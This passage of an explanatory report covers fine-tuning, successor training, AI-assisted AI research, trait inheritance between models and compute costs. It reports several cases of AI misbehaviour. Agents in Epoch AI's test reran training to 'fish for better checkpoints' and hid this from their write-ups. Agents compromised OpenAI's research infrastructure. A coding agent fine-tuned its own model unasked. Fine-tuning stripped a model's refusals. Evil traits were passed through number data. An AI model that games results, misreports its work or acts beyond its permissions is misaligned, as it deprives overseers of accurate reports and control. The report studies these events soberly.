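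Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability that the model already has. Before fine-tuning, the base models in PostTrainBench scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25%, and they often failed to answer in the required form. Worked examples in the prompt raised their score to 22.6% with no change to the weights. On the function-call test, the models' score rose from 1.5% to 92% with TrainExplorer, and ten hours on one chip probably did not teach them all of that from scratch.

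A small shift in the probabilities can also change a single token and, with it, the rest of the answer. For example, a model stops writing when it produces a special token, the end marker. Gao and colleagues found that some agents had trained models without setting up this marker correctly, and those models failed to stop properly.

Refusing a request is also a learned behaviour, and further training can remove it. Irregular showed that an agent's update could remove a model's refusals, and that an updated model could reproduce sensitive information from its training data without access to the original source. The application and the coding agent used the same weights, so the update changed both.

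## How is a successor model trained, and how much of the work does AI do?

A variant starts from existing weights, while the clearest kind of successor starts from random numbers that its developer spends months turning into a working model. The developer still has the code, data and test results from the last model, as well as the model itself, which can do some of the work.

### From small experiments to a base model

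Researchers first have to find out what to change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of AI, describes the usual process. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it and build the software to try it at scale. If it works, they add it to the core training run of a main model.

A full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers train small models and extrapolate. They compare designs by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Researchers average this over a large sample of text.

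Suppose a developer tries two designs, each at three sizes. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts design A's loss by 10% and design B's by 12%.

| Training compute | Loss, design A | Loss, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (extrapolated) | 2.13 | 1.90 |

The developer would choose A after the first experiment and B after the third. No model can predict text perfectly, so real curves eventually flatten out, and real forecasts use a longer formula to account for this. Records of earlier experiments, including failed ones, are valuable at this stage because they keep the developer from repeating mistakes.

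Engineers next prepare the training text, such as web pages, books and program code. They remove duplicates and junk, then decide how much of each kind to include. An older model can help them filter. Having a large model read billions of pages would take too long, so engineers can have it rate a sample, train a small, fast model to imitate the ratings, and run the small model on everything. The older model can also write new text, such as maths problems with worked solutions, and a program can throw out the solutions that reach a wrong answer. The new model also learns from older models by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote.

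In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software sets every weight to a small random value and then adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens. This usually takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The software saves the weights at intervals so engineers can go back to the last good version if a machine fails or the loss suddenly jumps. Much of the code may come from earlier runs, but the weights are new, so a developer can't simply average a successor's weights with its predecessor's, as it could with two variants of the same model.

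### Post-training, testing and release

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, through the same supervised and reinforcement learning that developers use to make variants. The predecessor can write example answers, play the part of a user, and grade answers that no program can check. This also passes its biases on to the successor. If a grader slightly favors longer answers, training will make the successor wordier, even if nobody intended it.

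Testing starts during training. Developers measure what the model can do, look for dangerous skills, and try to get round its refusals. Reusing the predecessor's tests lets them compare the two models, but a test becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for models to fix. He reports that the best model scored about 2% when the test came out in late 2023, and that Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%. If a successor also scored in the nineties, it might be slightly or enormously better, and the test couldn't measure how much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with measuring the skills that AI research needs.

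Release adds little to the weights themselves. The developer writes a system prompt, sets up the serving software and starts the first running copies.

### Borderline cases

Many models that developers present as new generations did not start training from random weights. Whether such a model counts as a trained successor or a fine-tuned variant usually depends on where its weights came from when training began.

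| Case | Weights at the start | Form |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training on an old base | The old base model's | Variant |
| Continued pretraining | The old base model's | Usually a variant |
| Distillation into a new model | Random | Successor |
| Distillation into an existing model | The existing model's | Variant of the existing model |
| Distillation into a cut-down copy of the teacher | The teacher's, with parts removed | Variant of the teacher |

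According to The Decoder, OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini all build on GPT-4o, which makes them examples of new post-training on an old base. They behave very differently from GPT-4o and have new names, but by descent they are variants of it. A developer can also start from the base model instead of the chatbot it released, which makes the old and new chatbots siblings rather than parent and child.

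Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training on a large amount of new text. Developers use it, for example, to add recent facts or another language. If a model was first trained on ten trillion tokens and is now trained on another half a trillion, the result is plainly an edit of the old weights. If the developer instead adds new layers and trains on twenty trillion more, the old weights were only a starting point, and "successor" fits better. No sharp line separates an edited model from a successor, and the developer needs the old model's file to make either.

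In distillation, the old model contributes its outputs rather than its weights. Engineers call the old model the teacher and the new one the student. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if people had written them.

A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher, describing a flat, gives "sunny" 0.6, "quiet" 0.3 and "central" 0.1. A student that trains on one written answer sees only the word the teacher happened to pick. A student that trains on the probabilities learns about all three words at once. Its loss is

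−(0.6 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the student's own probabilities for the three words. If these are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.986. It reaches its minimum, 0.898, when the student's probabilities are exactly the teacher's. Training on probabilities therefore pushes the student to copy the teacher's doubts as well as its choices.

The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, so developers often use distillation to make small, cheap models. A small model sold alongside the teacher, rather than replacing it, is a successor only in a loose sense, but it isn't a variant, because none of the teacher's weights went into it. Training a student on the teacher's written answers doesn't require the teacher's file. Anyone who can send the teacher prompts can collect those answers, so a company can train its own model using a rival's closed one.

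### How much of the work AI does

Existing models now write most of the code at the companies that train their successors. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code is not the same as more progress. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects that even this was too high.

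OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents finish a research task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures from OpenAI's latest estimates, published in November. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs and serves models (25%). OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

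Agents that need help can still be useful. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

None of these figures is direct evidence that new models arrive sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks looking for such evidence at Anthropic, where it saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But the estimated speed-up ranges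 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The closest case to a model producing another model for the market dates from July 2026, when OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical description, the system card, does not mention this contribution. Sol also helped with only one stage of training, and the researchers it worked for had already decided to make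 Luna.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Claude is very good at some research tasks with a fixed goal. For each new model, Anthropic supplies code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code is, so this result does not mean that real training runs would speed up 52-fold.

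Another Anthropic experiment left more of the work to AI. A team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and it proposed and ran all its own experiments. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

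Epoch AI, a research group, ran a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. This is a strong method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It was too new for either model to have seen.

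Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

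Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but it still fell short of the original. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole problem, because these models had trouble even when the idea was already available to them.

Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results may differ mostly because of what their agents were measured against. Anthropic compared its agents with a week's work by two people. Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished invention, good enough for a research paper, and asked them to improve on an already strong baseline.

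Kirgis and colleagues also removed the fixed score. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data could detect that new data differs from its training data. The papers' authors graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

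The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, but their judgement was much worse than their engineering. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems for reviews. Those systems raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

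Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Much of that development may consist of raising well-defined scores, which agents do far better.

### Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

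Clark argues that AI progress needs few brilliant ideas. A breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes along once every several years. In between, researchers build a bigger system, fix what breaks and repeat, and AI systems are already good at most of that work. He concedes that they have not yet shown they can invent radically new ideas, but thinks they could improve themselves without them, though more slowly.

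The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence against an early date. They also suggest that Clark's division between inspiration and hard work omits judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plausible ideas, close to the human authors' own, and did the hard work, but they failed at judging whether an experiment was good enough and when to change course. A developer needs that judgement in routine scaling too, where a wrong decision can waste a full-size training run.

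Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving. It selected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

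AI has also begun to supply ideas for real successors. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The failed research projects used models from mid-2026, more than two years before Clark's deadline. They are good evidence that a model could not have replaced its developers that summer, but much weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028.

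### Doing the work and deciding on it

Clark's forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he imagined telling a system "Make a better version of yourself" and having it do the rest alone. People would still have to give the instruction and let the system use the chips.

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. When the company sorted its agents' output using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI, high-level planning made up only a tiny share. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

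In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent fine-tuned its own model without being asked, which shows that an AI can make a variant without a person deciding that it should. That agent already had the weights and the training tools. To pretrain a large successor, an agent would need thousands of chips for weeks, which are hard to get without anyone noticing.

People can also keep making the decisions but understand less of what they are deciding. Anthropic's engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, so another Claude now checks every proposed change first. A research manager who relied on Fable 5's write-up in Epoch AI's test might have approved a full-size training run for a method that did nothing.

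## What do copies, variants and successors inherit?

A running copy inherits its parent's weights exactly. Computers copy files without error, and software can check the result against the original. Bacteria also reproduce by copying, but they make occasional mistakes, so even a colony grown from a single cell contains some variation. A thousand running copies of one model have identical weights, so they all share any fault in the model.

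A copy does not inherit what happened in other copies' sessions, unless the software passes on a transcript or saved notes.

### How much of its parent a variant keeps

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it often leaves many of them almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%.

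Part of the first result comes from rounding. In the common 16-bit format, the values that can be stored near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size has to shift by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding hides many tiny updates and makes the share of unchanged weights look larger, although reinforcement learning does also tend to leave certain weights alone.

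The changes also overlap between runs more than chance would predict. In one test by Mukherjee and colleagues, two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with about 37% if the changes had been independent.

Counting the changed weights doesn't show whether a variant still behaves like its parent, since a small change can have a large effect. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested behaviour directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, training every combination three times with different random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, including anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards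 it.

If biases came mainly from the fine-tuning data, models with the same data should have had similar scores. In fact the base model mattered more:

| Pairs of models | Average distance between their bias scores |
|---|---|
| Same base model | 1.18 |
| Different base models | 1.33 |
| Same fine-tuning data | 1.24 |
| Different fine-tuning data | 1.28 |

These differences are modest. But when an algorithm divided the models into two groups using more detailed scores, without information about the models' history, the groups matched the two base models with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in variants of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had made with full fine-tuning.

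Related models answer similarly enough that researchers can use a model's answers to help trace its ancestry. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models, turned the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compressed these into a short "DNA" for each model. Models with similar DNA give similar answers. Comparing the models' DNA uncovered undocumented relationships, but similar answers don't prove descent, because unrelated developers may train on the same text.

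*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that a variant's measured similarity to its ancestor fell with every round of fine-tuning, but that the link remained detectable after several rounds. The number of rounds affected similarity more than a change of subject in the fine-tuning data did.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest study of AI descent, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It builds family trees from the parent models that developers list on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

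Laufer and colleagues then compared models by their metadata, the labels on the site for details such as licence, languages and task. They looked only at fine-tuned models, which normally have one parent, as in asexual reproduction. Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. However, siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, the opposite of what random mutation would produce.

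Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child matches the parent on eight traits, but two siblings match each other on about 6.4 on average, because each has its own changes. If both children change the same two traits in the same way, they match each other on all ten but match the parent on eight. The Hugging Face data look more like the second case.

Several traits drifted in a consistent direction:

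- **Licences** changed between parent and child in 15% of cases, usually from restrictive to permissive ones. Many of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence.
- **Tasks** changed in 23% of cases. Models for translation, for instance, tended to come before models for generating text.
- **Languages** became fewer, and the lists drifted towards English alone.
- **Model cards** became shorter. A child's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

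These are changes in how people describe models. Laufer and colleagues did not examine weights or test behaviour, and some of the "traits", such as the licence a developer chooses, are not properties of the weights. Two siblings may have similar labels because their developers used the same software to fill them in, and a variant whose label lists only English may still answer well in French. The study is good evidence that people push a model's descendants in similar directions, but it doesn't measure how faithfully abilities or values pass from one generation to the next.

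### Passing on what a model has learned

Animals rarely pass on through their genes the skills and physical changes they acquire during their lives. A blacksmith's children aren't born with strong arms. Exceptions elsewhere in biology include bacteria that store fragments of a virus's DNA after an infection and pass them on, along with the resistance they provide.

This kind of inheritance is normal for variants. Anyone who fine-tunes the letting agency's Lisbon model starts from the weights its training produced. Later training may overwrite what the parent learned, but the variant does not have to relearn anything from scratch.

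Later models can also inherit experience from a session if a developer trains them on the transcript. The developer can choose which experiences to use, keeping successful attempts and discarding failures.

### What reaches a successor

A successor that starts from random weights inherits none of this directly. It can still inherit its developer's data, design and training methods, along with text its predecessor wrote.

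Developers now commonly train models on text from other models. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that the developers of recent model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, have used model-written answers, reasoning and records of agents' work to train other models. A model trained on such text can learn facts, style and habits from it.

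Measuring how much a full-size successor inherits from its predecessor's text would require training it twice, once with that text and once without. That would be extremely expensive, so most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning small models.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Some traits can pass through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

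1. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in an open-weight Qwen model. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had the same base model.

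To see why the base matters, suppose that raising one internal value in a model makes it mention cats more often and choose the digit 7 slightly more often. The teacher's prompt raises this value, so the teacher's number sequences contain a few extra 7s. A student with the same base can learn to produce the extra 7s by raising the same value, which also makes it mention cats more often. In a model with a different base, the value that affects 7s may not affect how often the model mentions cats.

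Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a mechanism of this kind that involves many internal values at once. The teacher's prompt shifted its internal values in a roughly constant direction, and training shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. Students acquired almost none of the trait when the researchers removed that shift from the teacher while it wrote numbers, but did acquire it when the researchers added the shift without any prompt. Using a shift taken from OLMo to predict the numbers written by another model, Qwen, made the predictions worse.

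The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. With the same system prompt in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at one adapter size, compared with 8.9% before training. When they tested it without a system prompt, this fell to 12.9%. The effect was also weaker when the adapter was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found that full fine-tuning transferred no preferences in any of three models.

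More training data can make the effect stronger and more precise. A student trained by a teacher that prefers tigers may at first prefer lions, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a related trait can even transfer more strongly than the teacher's own. Dong and colleagues trained students for sixteen animals. The teacher's animal stood out above all the alternatives in two cases with 1,000 examples and in fourteen with 40,000.

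The researchers also transferred traits between model families. They told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, had it write unrelated data, removed all model names from the data, and trained a Gemma student on the result. In all five cases, the assigned identity became the student's top choice after 20,000 to 100,000 examples. To rule out ordinary effects of training on Qwen's output, they compared these students with others whose Qwen teacher had no assigned identity. Using a different base model therefore weakens this kind of inheritance but doesn't always prevent it.

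Hidden inheritance can include harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues prompted the teacher to be evil and again showed the student only numbers. After 40,000 examples, human judges rated 38% of the student's answers unsafe, compared with 3.3% for a control. Students can also inherit skills. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes students that improved at a teacher's speciality after training on its one-token answers to unrelated prompts. Each student had the same ancestor as its teacher.

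It is unclear how much of this applies to successors. Dong and colleagues trained their students as adapters on existing models and deliberately gave the teachers strong traits. Training from random weights changes every weight, and neither Nief's nor Blank's group found the effect when they trained every weight of an existing model. But a successor may be trained on far more model-written text than any of these students were. Inheritance through the visible content of that text is much better established.

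### Can a character spread without its weights?

In 2025, some GPT-4o users became attached to "awakened" personas, characters that presented themselves as conscious or becoming so. Users spread these personas by sharing prompts that brought them out. Most of the personas worked well only on GPT-4o, and users who tried to move them to other models usually found that the character changed.

Researchers then tested whether fine-tuning could transfer such a character more faithfully. They took a persona's prompt from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations to make a variant that supported it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked this variant, in character, what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the answers into a list of topics, behaviours and things to avoid, then played users in 50 new conversations with the persona. The researchers fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-4o on those 50 conversations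 alone, and later used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, which has a different base and comes from a different company.

In the first test, each model rated seven descriptions of what it might be, from −2 to +2, without the persona's prompt. A model's score was its rating of the persona minus its average rating of the other six. The unmodified GPT-4o scored −1.08, the variant that supported the persona scored +0.88, and that variant's offspring scored +1.38. Training raised Llama's score only from +0.25 to +0.42.

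In the second test, the original persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick its own. A score near 50% means the persona could not tell the difference.

| Source of the other answer | Did that model have the persona's prompt? | How often the original picked its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original itself | Yes | 52% |
| GPT-4o offspring | Yes | 58% |
| GPT-4o offspring | No | 98% |
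| Fine-tuned Llama | Yes | 52% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o | Yes | 22% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o | No | 100% |

The experiment separates two things a model might inherit: weights and character. The fine-tuned Llama derives its weights from Meta's model, but its character came from a variant of GPT-4o. A family tree based on character would make the GPT-4o variant its parent, even though the two models would belong to different families in a tree based on weights. The character was passed on through a prompt and 50 conversations, which take up far less space than a file of weights and don't require access to the original model's weights.

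The recognition test, however, is weak evidence that fine-tuning transferred the character. The offspring passed only with the persona's prompt, and the original usually mistook even an unmodified GPT-4o's answers for its own when that model had the same prompt. The prompt may therefore explain most of the result. Llama's 52% is open to the same doubt without a comparison to an unmodified Llama given the prompt. The rating test used no prompt, so it is better evidence of a change in the weights, but it ran only four times per model and measured which description a model preferred, not how it behaved over a long conversation.

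The judge was also unreliable. An earlier version favoured exaggerated imitations, choosing the fine-tuned Llama over the original 74% of the time, and the researchers then rewrote its instructions. With only 50 questions, the offspring's 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%, so the original may have had some ability to tell them apart.

The researchers initiated the persona's spread. They chose the persona, built the variant that supported it, gave it a more capable model as an assistant and arranged the training. The persona contributed a description of what to preserve and its side of the conversations.

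## How do the compute costs compare?

Fine-tuning a model on 50 conversations takes very little computing, while pretraining a large one can occupy thousands of chips for months. Two short formulas give a rough comparison using only the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes.

### Two formulas

If N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, then

training ≈ 6ND FLOP

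inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token

Both formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). Researchers still use them. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that extrapolate from small training runs, uses the same factor of 6.

The inference formula has a factor of 2 because, for every token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. The letting agency's formula took three operations for two weights, rather than four, because there was nothing to add the first product to. In a matrix with thousands of columns, one missing addition makes almost no difference.

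Training begins with the same calculation and then works backwards from the error. *CWM* (2025), which introduces an open-weight coding model, explains why the backward part takes twice as many operations. For each weight, the software calculates a correction and also how the error would change if the weight's input changed. Earlier layers need the second result to calculate their own corrections. The initial calculation and these two each take about 2N operations per token, so the total is about 6N.

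Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. Training on D tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as running the finished model on 3D tokens, whatever the model's size.

### One model, four jobs

Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same compute as running it on 45 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the same formula, or 150,000 times less, because D is smaller. Training a LoRA adapter instead would reduce this by up to a third, since the software doesn't have to calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

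Each day, a session running continuously at 50 tokens a second produces 4.32 million tokens and uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The training run uses as much compute as about 10 million days of such a session, and the fine-tune uses as much as 69 days.

Averaging two fine-tuned versions of the model takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, the same as processing a single token. Reading the two files from disk takes far longer than averaging them. Searching for a good merge takes more compute because every candidate needs testing. Testing 1,000 candidates on 1,000 questions each, with 500 tokens per answer, takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, somewhat more than the fine-tune.

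To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The table uses 35% and a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, which EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports as the mid-October figure for actual rentals.

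| Job | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from random weights | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 million | $5.9 million |
| Fine-tune all its weights | 100 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 14 | $40 |
| Run one session for a day | 4.3 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 | $0.57 |
| Average two fine-tuned versions | None | 6 × 10¹⁰ | Almost none | Under a cent |

A thousand H100s would finish the training run in 90 days. The run would cost $13.9 million at 15% utilisation, or $7.6 million at $3.53 per GPU-hour, the median advertised price that EconoTimes reports. The dollar figures are therefore accurate only to within a factor of two or three, but this uncertainty matters little because the jobs differ by factors of thousands.

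The fine-tuning figure is realistic for a small job. PostTrainBench gave each agent ten hours on one H100 to work on a much smaller model, which would cost $27 at this price. Failed attempts add to the cost, and looking for a new training method costs far more. Epoch AI gave each of its agents 3,000 GPU-hours, about 200 times what the example fine-tune takes.

### What one running copy costs

The $0.57 figure for a session assumes that the session shares its chip with many others. A session running alone on a chip would cost far more.

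To produce one token, the chip has to read all the weights from its memory, which is 60 GB at 16 bits per weight. It performs only two operations on each two-byte weight, or one per byte. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, gives one or two operations per byte as typical when few sessions share a chip, compared with the 200 to 300 the chip was built for.

A single session running at 50 tokens a second has to read 3,000 GB from memory every second, close to the most an H100 can manage. It uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity but still occupies the whole chip, which costs $66 a day to rent. Serving programs lower the cost per session by reading each weight once and applying it to the next token of many sessions. The cost per session falls as sessions are added, until the sessions' intermediate results fill the remaining memory.

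One running copy of the example model therefore costs about $66 a day, whether it serves one session or dozens. The training run costs as much as running that copy for 247 years, and the fine-tune costs about as much as running it for 14 hours.

Larger models need more chips. Hyperstack's 32-chip copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $2,100 a day at the same price. Launching it used about $16 of chip time, not counting the download.

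Because memory matters so much, 2N per token is a poor guide to how many sessions a given stock of chips can serve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. At 50 tokens a second per session, that is 10 million to 400 million simultaneous sessions.

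Growth in raw computing capacity is also a poor guide to how many more agents can be run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

### What the training formula leaves out

One technical gap in 6ND is that it ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. A model with 30 billion weights might have 60 layers and a width of 6,400, meaning that each layer handles 6,400 numbers per token. *CWM* gives a formula by which training this model on pieces of text 8,000 tokens long would take about 10% more arithmetic than 6ND, and training it on pieces of 100,000 tokens would take more than twice the 6ND figure. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this work because their texts were short relative to the width of their models.

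For a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, N should be the number of weights the model uses for each token. Counting all of Kimi K3's weights would overstate the amount of arithmetic by a factor of 27.

Reinforcement learning costs more than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. Writing takes 2N FLOP per token, and training on the result takes another 6N. If the example model makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems, with 1,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about four times the example fine-tune. But writing uses the chips less efficiently than training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, the job takes about 430 GPU-hours and costs about $1,200, or 30 times as much as the fine-tune.

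Generating training text with other models adds a little compute. If a model of the same size wrote one trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens, that would add 2% to the training compute. Using a larger model, or generating many answers and discarding most of them, would add more.

The largest omission from final-run figures is the compute used for everything the developer tries beforehand. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of it. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of research compute spending, respectively.

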